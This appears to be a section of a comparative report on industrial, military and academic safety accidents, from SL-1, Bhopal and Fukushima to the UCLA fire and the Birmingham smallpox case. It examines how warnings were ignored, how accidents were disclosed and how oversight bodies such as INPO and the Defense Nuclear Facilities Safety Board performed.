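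On January 3, 1961, three servicemen died at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho that a contractor ran for the Atomic Energy Commission. They were reconnecting the control rods after a shutdown. The job required lifting the central rod about 4 inches by hand, but one of them raised it about 20 inches. The reactor's power surged within milliseconds, and the steam explosion threw the vessel about 9 feet upward. The three men were the only people at the plant, and investigators never learned why the rod went so high. It may have stuck and then come loose, as the rods had been sticking more and more often.

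The commission announced the accident the next day. Its investigators found that the reactor had deteriorated and that responsibility for its safety was poorly defined. They also faulted a design in which moving a single rod could start a runaway reaction. American designers afterward adopted a standard requirement that a reactor stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully withdrawn. Like remote control at Los Alamos, this requirement had the advantage of not depending on the operator being careful.

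### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The near misses that Sagan found were mostly failures of warning and command. The United States has also accidentally dropped, burned and lost nuclear weapons. The Defense Department has publicly listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In several, the conventional explosives in a bomb went off, and at Palomares in Spain in 1966 the blasts scattered plutonium over farmland.

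In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The public heard about the crash at once, but the Air Force played down the danger. In a 1969 memo, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo and published it in 2013, 52 years after the crash. The switch arguably did its job, but the same type had malfunctioned in other incidents, so it was a poor last line of defense.

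Schlosser also obtained records of at least 700 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, involving 1,250 weapons. Many were minor, and the records use a broader definition than the official list, so the two totals are compatible. The difference between them shows how much an accident record can depend on who chooses the definition and which documents remain classified.

From 1968, the military required that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident be less than one in a million. Sandia met this standard, and made later weapons much safer, by combining two kinds of component. A "strong link" blocks the electrical signal that would detonate the weapon unless it receives a unique pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to detonate, designed to fail early in a fire, before heat can damage the strong link.

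Older weapons stayed in service without these parts. Sandia's engineers warned in 1974 that some of them could be dangerous in a fire and urged the government to modify or retire them. The Air Force kept nuclear missiles with known safety problems on bombers ready for takeoff until 1990, when the defense secretary ordered their removal after pressure from Congress and the press. In this case the warning had reached the people who could act on it, but they put other priorities first.

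### Rocky Flats and its overseers

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made the plutonium parts for most American nuclear weapons. The federal government owned it, while Dow Chemical ran it until 1975 and Rockwell International until the end of 1989. Plutonium shavings can ignite by themselves in air, and the plant had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. After the 1969 fire, independent scientists measured plutonium in the soil outside the fence. Officials replied that most of it came from leaking waste drums and the 1957 fire. The public therefore learned of the 1957 release about twelve years after it happened.

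After the fires, the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Energy Department still set most of the plant's safety rules and judged whether the contractor had followed them, while also depending on the plant's output. In June 1989, FBI agents and environmental officials raided the plant to investigate illegal handling of waste. Rockwell, the contractor at the time, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The company protested that the Energy Department had known about its practices. The department had paid it performance bonuses during those years.

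At Rocky Flats, the government and its contractor both knew about the practices at issue, and both wanted production to continue. This was a greater problem than warnings getting lost between them, which organization theory predicts when the government owns a plant and a company runs it. The contractor also had little to fear from lawsuits over nuclear accidents, because the government had agreed to cover most of the cost. It therefore had the weak financial incentives of a state body as well as a company's interest in its fee.

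In 1988, after years of reported problems at several weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check on the Energy Department. The board is an independent civilian agency with up to five members, and its staff inspect the plants and laboratories. When it makes a formal recommendation, the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject it. The board cannot fine a contractor or close a plant itself, so it relies on publicity and access. The Energy Department tried to restrict that access in 2018, and Congress strengthened the board's legal right to information the following year.

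### Two nuclear navies

The US Navy's reactor program is the strongest case for military control of a dangerous technology. Hyman Rickover, who led it from the late 1940s until 1982, personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. Those he chose trained for about a year, half of it operating a reactor on land, before they served on a nuclear ship. Examiners regularly boarded the ships to drill the crews, and a crew that did badly could lose permission to operate its reactor.

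Rickover insisted that one identifiable person be responsible for each piece of work. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which gave him unusual independence. An admiral in a hurry to get a ship to sea could not overrule him on technical matters. His representatives at shipyards and contractors reported directly to him. His successors normally serve for eight years, far longer than most officers stay in a post. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators cited Rickover's naval program as a model of the independent technical authority that NASA lacked.

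According to the Navy, its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people. The program has still had failures. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe burst and the reactor shut down, leaving the crew without the power to drive it to the surface. In 2007, the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records, and the captain lost his command. In 2014, the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a reactor training site.

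The Navy is the main source for its own reactor safety record, and the civilian board that oversees the weapons plants has no authority over naval reactors. GAO reviewed the program's laboratories and land-based reactors in 1991 and found no significant safety deficiencies. This provides some outside support, but a single review of sites on land can't confirm decades of safe operation at sea.

The Soviet navy used similar technology for the same purpose and had a far worse record. The table shows four of its reactor accidents.

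| Submarine | Year | What went wrong | Deaths soon afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-19 | 1961 | A reactor lost its cooling water and had no backup cooling system | 8 |
| K-11 | 1965 | Workers raised the reactor lid during refueling, and the control rods came up with it | None known |
| K-27 | 1968 | The liquid-metal coolant became clogged and part of the core overheated | 9 |
| K-431 | 1985 | Workers raised the reactor lid during refueling, and the control rods came up with it | 10 |

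Haste and secrecy explain the gap between the Soviet and American accident records better than fleet size does, since the Soviet Union built about 250 nuclear submarines and the United States about 200. Soviet leaders rushed K-19 into service to catch up with the Americans, and its accident stayed secret for almost thirty years. The accidents on K-11 and K-431 were nearly identical, although the navy had twenty years between them to make sure every refueling crew knew the danger.

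The US Army lost control of its SL-1 reactor in much the same way as in these two accidents, while Rickover was running dozens of reactors for the Navy. Both American programs were military and worked with the Atomic Energy Commission. Their different safety records are further evidence that the type of institution matters less than who can stop the work and whether anyone passes on the lessons.

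American nuclear-powered ships regularly visit foreign ports, and Japan, for one, takes its own radiation measurements when they do. A release as large as K-431's would be very difficult to conceal there, but secrecy could still hide a smaller failure at sea.

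## Accident investigations in firms

Companies cannot classify an accident as secret, and most of the worst corporate disasters became public within hours or days. The warnings that preceded them usually took much longer to come out. Like the military cases, the cases below cannot show how often accidents happen, but they help test the predictions that managers discount warnings when delay is expensive and that owners take more care when they have more to lose.

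### Bhopal

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned just over half of the Indian subsidiary that made pesticides in the city of Bhopal. Early on December 3, 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic ingredient, escaped from a storage tank. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) puts the immediate deaths at 3,800 or more, and cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

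Water had entered the tank and set off a violent reaction, but people still disagree about how it got there. Broughton thinks a faulty valve let in about a ton of water that workers were using to clean pipes. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, first by Sikh extremists and then by a disgruntled employee. Its consultants argued in 1988 that the cleaning water could not have reached the tank, so someone must have attached a hose directly to it. Many independent sources have disputed the sabotage theory.

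Whether the cause was a mistake or sabotage matters less than it might seem, because the plant had almost no working defenses against either. Staff had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit to use it elsewhere. The scrubber, which neutralized escaping gas, had been off for three weeks, and the flare, which burned it, had been out of service for three months. The scrubber and flare were too small to stop a release of this size, but refrigeration would have slowed the reaction and given the operators more time. Storing less of the chemical would have helped most. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese companies refused to keep it in big tanks.

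The Bhopal plant was losing money and running at a quarter of its capacity, and in July 1984 local managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale. The company had cut staff, training and maintenance. Union Carbide engineers from the United States had visited in 1982 and warned that a serious leak was possible. Local officials also knew of safety problems but did not want to lose a large employer.

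An operator at the Bhopal plant noticed a small leak at about 11 p.m., but most residents found out when the gas reached them. Doctors did not know which gas their patients had been exposed to, and twenty years later the company had still not disclosed exactly what the cloud contained. India passed a general environmental law in 1986 and tightened its factory law in 1987. According to *Learning from the past to plan for the future*, a 1986 American law, passed partly in response to Bhopal, required companies to tell the public which chemicals they used.

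In 1989, Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million over the Bhopal gas leak. The figure was based partly on a disputed count of 3,000 deaths and 102,000 permanent disabilities. By October 2003, officials had awarded compensation to 554,895 injured people and 15,310 survivors of the dead. An equal split of the settlement would have given each of them about $820. Families of the dead received an average of $2,200. Broughton cites an estimate that the bill would have exceeded $10 billion at the rates American courts were awarding to asbestos victims. Union Carbide's shares rose 7% on news of the settlement. In 2023, India's Supreme Court rejected the government's request for more money.

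### Three vaccine makers

The best-known biological accidents at companies involved vaccines, which manufacturers often make from large amounts of live pathogen. On April 12, 1955, the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of the announcement that it worked. Manufacturers made it by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company. Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27 at the government's request. Some batches had contained live virus, which caused about 40,000 mild cases of polio, paralyzed about 200 people and killed 10. The victims included relatives and neighbors who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

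Clumps of material in Cutter's polio vaccine had shielded some virus from the formaldehyde, and the safety tests used samples too small to detect it reliably. Dugway's tests for live anthrax later had the same weakness. Cutter had found live virus in about a third of its batches and discarded those without telling the government, which did not require it to report them. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had also found live virus in Cutter's samples in 1954, but her superiors did not act on her warning. After the accident, the government briefly suspended polio vaccination, required better filtering and more sensitive tests, and expanded its small vaccine regulator.

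A government-funded research institute at Pirbright in southern England shared a site with Merial, a company that made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease. The disease rarely infects people but spreads so easily among livestock that governments slaughter whole herds. In August 2007, a farmer a few miles away reported sick cattle, and the next day officials announced an outbreak, which eventually reached eight farms. Garbuglia and colleagues note that the strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in animals, so suspicion quickly fell on Pirbright.

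The institute and Merial both used the strain, but the institute handled less than 10 milliliters at a time while Merial grew it in volumes of 10,000 liters. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably left in Merial's wastewater, leaked from a damaged drain and reached the first farm on vehicles from a building site. Merial treated its wastewater with acid, which did not reliably kill all the virus, and relied on the institute's treatment plant at the far end of the drain to kill the rest.

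The institute, Merial and the agriculture ministry had known for years that the drain needed replacing, but had not agreed on who would pay. As at Rocky Flats, the organizations had received the warning but did not act on it. The ministry also inspected the site while funding much of the institute's research. The government later gave the inspections to its workplace safety regulator.

The 2019 accident in Lanzhou, in northwest China, took longer to discover. From late July to August 20, a factory making brucellosis vaccine for livestock used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live bacteria over the neighborhood. Brucellosis causes fever and joint pain that can last for years. Staff and students at the nearby Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute began to test positive in November. Garbuglia and colleagues place the leak at the institute, but city health officials traced it to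 the factory, which belonged to a state-controlled company.

Officials explained the cause in December 2019, four months after the leak ended, and regulators withdrew the factory's licenses for brucellosis vaccine the next month. Officials waited until September 2020 to reveal that thousands of people in the city had tested positive, and by the end of November the count had reached 10,528. The factory was a commercial manufacturer, but its owner and its regulators both answered to the state, so the slow disclosure may be better evidence about the government than about companies.

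### Fukushima and Davis-Besse

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left their homes. Radiation killed few people, if any, but more than 2,000 died from the strain of the evacuation and its aftermath.

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters, well above the plant's ground level of 10 meters, but executives asked for more research instead of building defenses. TEPCO gave the regulator this estimate only four days before the tsunami. The commission found that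 the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut all power to the plant, but had not ordered any protection.

The public knew of the 2011 emergency at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant the same day, but its operator, TEPCO, did not admit to a meltdown for two months. TEPCO acknowledged in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". Japan replaced the nuclear regulator with a more independent one in 2012 and kept most of its reactors closed for years while they met stricter rules.

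Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident, wrote in the English version of its report that the accident's causes lay in Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. Critics replied that this excused the people who had made the decisions. The record of another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, supports the critics. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's epicenter than Fukushima Daiichi, but the company had built it almost 15 meters above the sea, and it shut down safely.

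At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, boric acid in the cooling water leaked through cracked tubes in the reactor's lid and slowly ate through more than 6 inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. Maintenance workers found the hole on March 5, 2002, after a tube they were repairing tipped over. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a burst lining would probably have led to a meltdown if the backup safety systems had also failed.

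The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had asked operators of similar plants to inspect these tubes by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to a mid-February shutdown, although it estimated that the risk was above the level it normally accepted.

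The NRC's inspectors had already seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but did not recognize what these meant. The agency rated FirstEnergy a "good performer," so it inspected the plant less. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. Tests had indicated that leaking acid could corrode steel at about 4 inches a year, fast enough to get through the lid in under two years, but few NRC staff knew about these tests.

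Within weeks of the discovery, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, accused FirstEnergy of failing to report thick acid deposits in 1998 (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). The plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, and the company paid $28 million to settle with the Justice Department. The NRC also required more thorough inspections of reactor lids, but GAO found that the NRC had no plan to get better at spotting early signs of decline.

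In most of these cases, managers or officials were warned and put off an expensive response, as the theory predicts. But investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster, and nobody counts the warnings that companies heeded.

### What makes a company careful

Lawsuits were a weaker threat in these cases than economists usually assume. Even when a firm can afford to pay for the harm it caused, the law may let it pay far less, as it did with Union Carbide. After the Pirbright outbreak, an English court dismissed claims from farmers whose herds had not caught the disease but who had lost money because of restrictions on moving animals. Japanese law made TEPCO liable for nuclear damage without limit, but the government took control of the company in 2012 to keep it solvent. In 2022, a court ordered former TEPCO executives to pay 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned the order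 in 2025.

In 1958, a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but made it pay anyway, because it had sold a vaccine that was supposed to be safe. Such rulings encourage manufacturers to be careful, but also to leave the business. So many had stopped making vaccines by the 1980s that Congress created a no-fault compensation fund.

Customers can make firms careful when they are the ones in danger. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, uses airlines as an example. In the 1950s, only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991, there were four or five a year, although flights had increased ten- to twentyfold, so the accident rate per flight had dropped by a factor of roughly 30 to 60, partly because of better technology. But in Bhopal,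 the people in danger were not Union Carbide's customers, and the farmers who were its customers had no reason to ask how it stored its chemicals.

Regulation may affect safety more than anything about the company does. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked on offshore oil and gas rigs were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. Differences in drilling conditions could explain some of this gap. Union Carbide's West Virginia plant was also safer than its sister plant in Bhopal, though a toxic leak in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to the hospital in 1985. Having regulators is not enough, since officials had warning signs before the accidents at Cutter, Fukushima and Davis-Besse.

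### Responsible Care and INPO

Companies can also regulate one another. After Bhopal, the main trade association of American chemical companies required its members to join Responsible Care, a program with more than 100 recommended practices for safety and pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions the plants had to report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

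Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The second result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the program. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. Members' emissions still fell, since the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions dropped by almost half.

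American nuclear companies had formed a stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The table compares the two, using descriptions from King and Lenox and from the National Commission.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 chemical companies | Every US nuclear operator, 26 companies in 2010 |
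| Who checks | Each company assesses itself | About 20 inspectors spend two weeks at each site every two years |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | The chief executives of all members, and their insurer |
| What a poor performer risks | Gentle pressure, with expulsion as an unused last resort | Questions from other chief executives, higher premiums and a report to the regulator |

At a private meeting, INPO's president reads the chief executives every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. Anyone whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. INPO inspectors found serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, from 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC closed the plant in 1987. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

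King and Lenox attribute INPO's strength mainly to the NRC, which could punish companies that ignored INPO. INPO also had few members, and they competed little on price. Each had good reason to worry about the worst operator, because another meltdown anywhere might have closed every plant. A chemical company could more easily hope that the public would blame someone else. Nuclear plants improved substantially. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that a typical reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and that most plants now had none. Workers' collective radiation dose fell by a factor of seven.

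There are good reasons to doubt that sanctions explain the difference. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. Nuclear plants might have improved without INPO, since the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and plants earn more when they run without interruption. INPO was inspecting Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. It keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether its grades are accurate, and the insurer that uses those grades may miss whatever INPO misses.

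Responsible Care may also have worked better than King and Lenox's results suggest, because they measured pollution rather than accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The larger estimate is valid only if pressure from pollution regulators made firms more likely to join without directly affecting their accidents. It would be too high if that pressure also made managers more careful.

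The same researchers found in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) that Responsible Care plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. One explanation for the contrast is that companies took the program seriously where it saved them money, since an explosion destroys their own equipment while pollution mostly harms other people.

From 2005, Responsible Care required outside auditors to certify its members, which should have helped if the main problem was a lack of independent checking. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports a similar result for emissions. No regulator comparable to the NRC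 backed these auditors, so the findings are consistent with King and Lenox's view that inspection needs sanctions to work, but also with the simpler view that the NRC was mainly responsible for improving safety in the nuclear industry.

### Production plants and research laboratories

Every accident described here happened at a production plant, except the one at Pirbright, which probably began at one. The surveys in which companies did better than universities covered research laboratories, so their results are consistent with a company having careful chemists and a dangerous factory.

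Production is more dangerous mainly because of its scale. Merial's batches of foot-and-mouth virus were about a million times as large as the institute's samples. In 2014, a vaccine plant in Belgium accidentally released 45 liters of concentrated live poliovirus into its wastewater, far more than most research projects use. Production also runs for years, so equipment wears out and people get used to its faults, and every day of repairs costs sales. But the work is repetitive, which makes it easier to write good procedures and notice when something changes, while researchers know less about what will happen.

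Universities rarely run anything the size of the Bhopal plant, so comparing their worst accidents with those of companies would make universities look safer than they are. Governments do run large plants, so it would be fairer to compare Bhopal and Lanzhou with the Soviet anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk and the plutonium works at Rocky Flats. In both groups, managers kept production going with broken or inadequate safeguards, which gives little reason to prefer either type of owner.

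Evidence on whole companies separates research from manufacturing less clearly. Dow's low injury rate included its factories, which shows that production need not injure many workers. The inspection scores of companies that hold select agents do not distinguish between the two activities. AI companies are also hard to classify because they experiment on new models while running services for millions of people.

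## Accident investigations in universities

Most university accidents involve one or two people and a small amount of material, so few lead to a public inquiry. The best-documented cases are those that killed or maimed someone or that an outsider revealed. These cases still help test the prediction that similar accidents recur in separate laboratories.

### The fire at UCLA

On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at UCLA, was drawing about 53 milliliters of tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a 60-milliliter plastic syringe. The plunger came out, and the liquid set fire to her clothes. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

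Baudendistel (2009) examined the causes of Sangji's accident for California's workplace safety agency in *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report*. Sangji had been in the job for 11 weeks and had done the reaction only once before. Her professor, Patrick Harran, had not discussed the chemical's dangers with her or checked that anyone had trained her. The senior researcher who supposedly trained her was unfamiliar with the manufacturer's instructions. A chemist at the manufacturer said he would put no more than 30 milliliters in a syringe of that size, and that a fire-resistant coat was the bare minimum.

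UCLA had plenty of warning before the accident. Its inspectors had found people working without lab coats in Harran's laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire*. In November 2007, burning ethanol put a graduate student from another laboratory in the hospital for about a week. A week before Sangji's accident, an explosion cut and burned a second student. Neither student was wearing a lab coat, and UCLA had not reported either accident to the state. The university's former chemical safety manager told Baudendistel that "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did."

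California fined UCLA $31,875 in May 2009, about 1% of the $3.2 million the university had given Harran to set up his laboratory. It fined UCLA about $68,000 more in 2010, partly because the university had not reported the 2007 accident. In December 2011, prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with felonies, probably the first US charges over an academic laboratory accident, according to Claims Journal (2012). The university called the charges outrageous and pointed out that the state's first investigation had found no willful violations.

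Prosecutors dropped the case against the board in July 2012, after it agreed to safety measures and a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Harran's case ended without a trial in 2014. Undark's *Warning* recounts that he agreed to community service and a $10,000 payment, and that UCLA had spent $4.5 million defending him. No court tested Baudendistel's findings, which he had written to support a manslaughter charge that prosecutors did not bring. Harran maintained that Sangji had been trained and that he reminded his staff to wear lab coats.

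Sangji's previous job allows an unusual comparison between a firm and a university. She had spent about four months at Norac Pharma, a chemical company that issued her five lab coats and never let her work in the laboratory without experienced chemists present. She watched her supervisor do each new experiment, then repeated it while the supervisor watched. This is one worker's experience, drawn from company records and managers who had good reason to emphasize how well they had supervised her.

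### The explosion at Texas Tech

On January 7, 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring a newly made explosive in a mortar when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. He had taken off his goggles after breaking up clumps in the powder, then gone back to stir it.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* reports that two students, one of them in the first year, had made about 10 grams of an explosive compound so that one batch would be enough for all their tests. Their professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams, a hundredth of that amount, but had told only some students and had not written it down. None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict limit. The two had found that small samples did not explode when wet, and assumed that a large one would not either.

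About three years earlier, another student in the same research groups had confused her units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor noticed at a group meeting and immediately divided the explosive into safer portions. The student who later lost his fingers was there, but nobody reported the near miss outside the groups or wrote a procedure to prevent another.

After the explosion, Texas Tech stopped this research for about four months, and partner universities stopped theirs for up to ten months. The Department of Homeland Security, which funded the work, added safety conditions to its university grants. The department had previously required approval for experiments on people, animals and altered DNA, but not for making explosives.

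The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone, counted 120 university laboratory accidents since 2001. Ménard and Trant put the toll at 96 serious injuries and three deaths. The 120 accidents amount to about one a year for every 9,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers then in academic laboratories. The true rate must be much higher, because the board called its information preliminary and there was no national reporting system. About half of the accidents happened at public universities in states where federal workplace safety rules did not cover those institutions, according to a board presentation.

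### Smallpox at Birmingham

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the world's last known natural case. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died on September 11. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered.

Shooter (1980), in *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, had no doubt that the virus came from this laboratory, but was less sure how it reached Parker. He thought it most likely travelled up a service duct, about 8 feet long, to a room where she made telephone calls several times a day. Alternatively, she might have breathed in the virus in a corridor or caught it from a visitor's hands or clothes. Some smallpox experts doubted that normal laboratory work could put enough virus into the air, though this laboratory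 handled very large quantities. The head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, died by suicide before the investigators could question him.

Britain's workplace safety regulator prosecuted the university, but magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university said this proved that it was in no way at fault. How the virus reached Parker remains unexplained, but the acquittal is not good evidence that it came from somewhere else. Shooter's team had checked other possible sources, including the monkeys that Parker sometimes photographed, and found no evidence for them.

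The same building may have been the source of an earlier outbreak. In 1966, smallpox infected 73 people, and the first known case was a photographer who used the same darkroom. Shooter thought the photographer had probably caught it from the laboratory too. The laboratory's methods were considered safe at the time, and the university held no formal inquiry.

Outside checks failed as well. An inspector for a national advisory group visited in 1976 and called the precautions very thorough, although the laboratory lacked the airlock and shower that an expert committee had recommended. The government approved the laboratory. According to Medical Independent's *On the results of laboratory accidents* (2021), Bedson sat on the body that demanded such measures. Four members of Shooter's team also belonged to the advisory group, so they were investigating their own group's decision.

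The government acted on some of Shooter's recommendations about inspecting and controlling laboratories. The accident also strengthened the World Health Organization's campaign to reduce the number of laboratories that kept the smallpox virus. By 1984, only two officially did, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

### Infections at Texas A&M and Chicago

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria. Tests also showed that three colleagues had been infected with Q fever, which is also caused by a select agent. The university did not report any of these infections until 2007. The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, first revealed them, according to Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing*.

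The CDC suspended all of Texas A&M's select agent research in June 2007, and the university paid a $1 million fine the next year, more than thirty times UCLA's first fine for a fatal accident. The suspension probably mattered more to the professors, because it stopped their work.

Malcolm Casadaban, a 60-year-old researcher at the University of Chicago, died of plague on September 13, 2009. He had worked with a weakened strain of the bacterium that cannot easily take up iron. The CDC's *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain* suggests that an undiagnosed genetic disorder, which caused iron to build up in his body, may have made up for this defect. He had missed some required safety training and did not always wear gloves, but investigators never learned how he became infected.

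Casadaban's death does not contradict the Federal Select Agent Program's record of no deaths, because this strain is exempt from the select agent rules. The exemption had a good reason, since in the CDC's tests 100 or fewer cells of a regulated strain were enough to kill half of the mice, while even 100 million cells of his strain killed fewer than 3%. But the program's record can't show that all work with plague bacteria is safe. The CDC urged researchers to handle weakened strains with at least BSL-2 precautions. *A Perilous Combination*, a later review of plague cases, still describes the strain as exempt.

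### When the public found out

| Accident | Who discovered the problem | When the public knew | When the main findings came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 | Hospital doctors who suspected smallpox | Within days of the diagnosis | July 1980 |
| Texas A&M, 2006 | A campaign group | About 14 months after the first infection | 2007 |
| UCLA, 2008 | State investigators, after an obvious fire | Within weeks | January 2012 |
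| Chicago, 2009 | Hospital staff, after the patient's death | Within about a week | February 2011 |
| Texas Tech, 2010 | Federal investigators, after an obvious explosion | Within two weeks | October 2011 |

The public heard quickly about every accident that killed or maimed someone. The infections at Texas A&M were much easier to hide, because the symptoms can resemble flu and everyone survived. The 2007 burns at UCLA were also easier to hide, and became public more than two years later. Universities therefore seem to be less successful at concealing deaths than secret military programs have been, but their record on lesser accidents gives no reason to trust that they will disclose them.

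Ministers received Shooter's report in December 1978 and sent a copy to a trade union that month, according to Hansard (1979), but legal disputes delayed its publication.

### The professor's authority

The National Research Council compares a principal investigator to the owner of a small business. The university can inspect the laboratory, but nobody above the principal investigator directs its daily work.

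At Texas Tech, safety staff often found violations and reported them to the professor and department head, but frequently nothing happened. The safety staff saw themselves as consultants and had no power to close a laboratory. They also answered to the vice president for finance, who had no direct authority over professors. Some professors thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them. After the explosion, the university moved the safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research funding.

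Student turnover adds to the problem. Harran told investigators that chemists in his field passed on their methods as "lore," a practice that spreads mistakes as easily as good technique.

Funders usually reward researchers for results and seldom punish them for accidents. Undark reported that no American professor had lost a job because a student was hurt or killed in their laboratory, and Harran kept winning federal grants while facing felony charges.

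This explanation fits the accidents at UCLA and Texas Tech well, but not every case. Casadaban was an experienced scientist, so student turnover does not explain why he worked without gloves. At Birmingham, outside experts approved a laboratory with known shortcomings. Most professors have similar authority but never have a fatal accident in their laboratories, and the 2012 survey found large differences between supervisors. A professor's authority probably makes a careless laboratory harder to correct, rather than making laboratories careless in general.

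### Whether the UCLA case changed behavior

UCLA was slow to change its laboratories. In August 2009, state inspectors found that it had not implemented the rules it had promised on protective clothing and training, according to the Daily Bruin (2012). The next month, Baudendistel went to interview the student who had been burned in 2007 and found him at a laboratory bench without a lab coat. The chemistry department made flame-resistant coats compulsory in 2010. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*, the university also doubled its inspections and, in 2011, set up a center for laboratory safety.

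For *Information, Communication, and Culture in the Management of Academic Laboratory Chemicals*, Weil (2012) interviewed safety staff, students and regulators about accidents at UCLA, Northwestern and Dartmouth. She concluded that each accident had led to better safety practices at the university where it happened. Interviews are good evidence that a university adopted new rules, but weaker evidence that people follow them.

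Outside those universities, Ménard and Trant found no evidence of fundamental change in academic chemistry more than ten years after Sangji's death. They cite a pilot study of 56 people in Canadian laboratories, in which only 40% said they always wore protective equipment. Another study found 107 mentions of 11 hazardous compounds, including tert-butyllithium, in chemistry papers, but only one paper gave a warning. The American Chemical Society has required safety warnings in its journals since 2017, but only "as appropriate."

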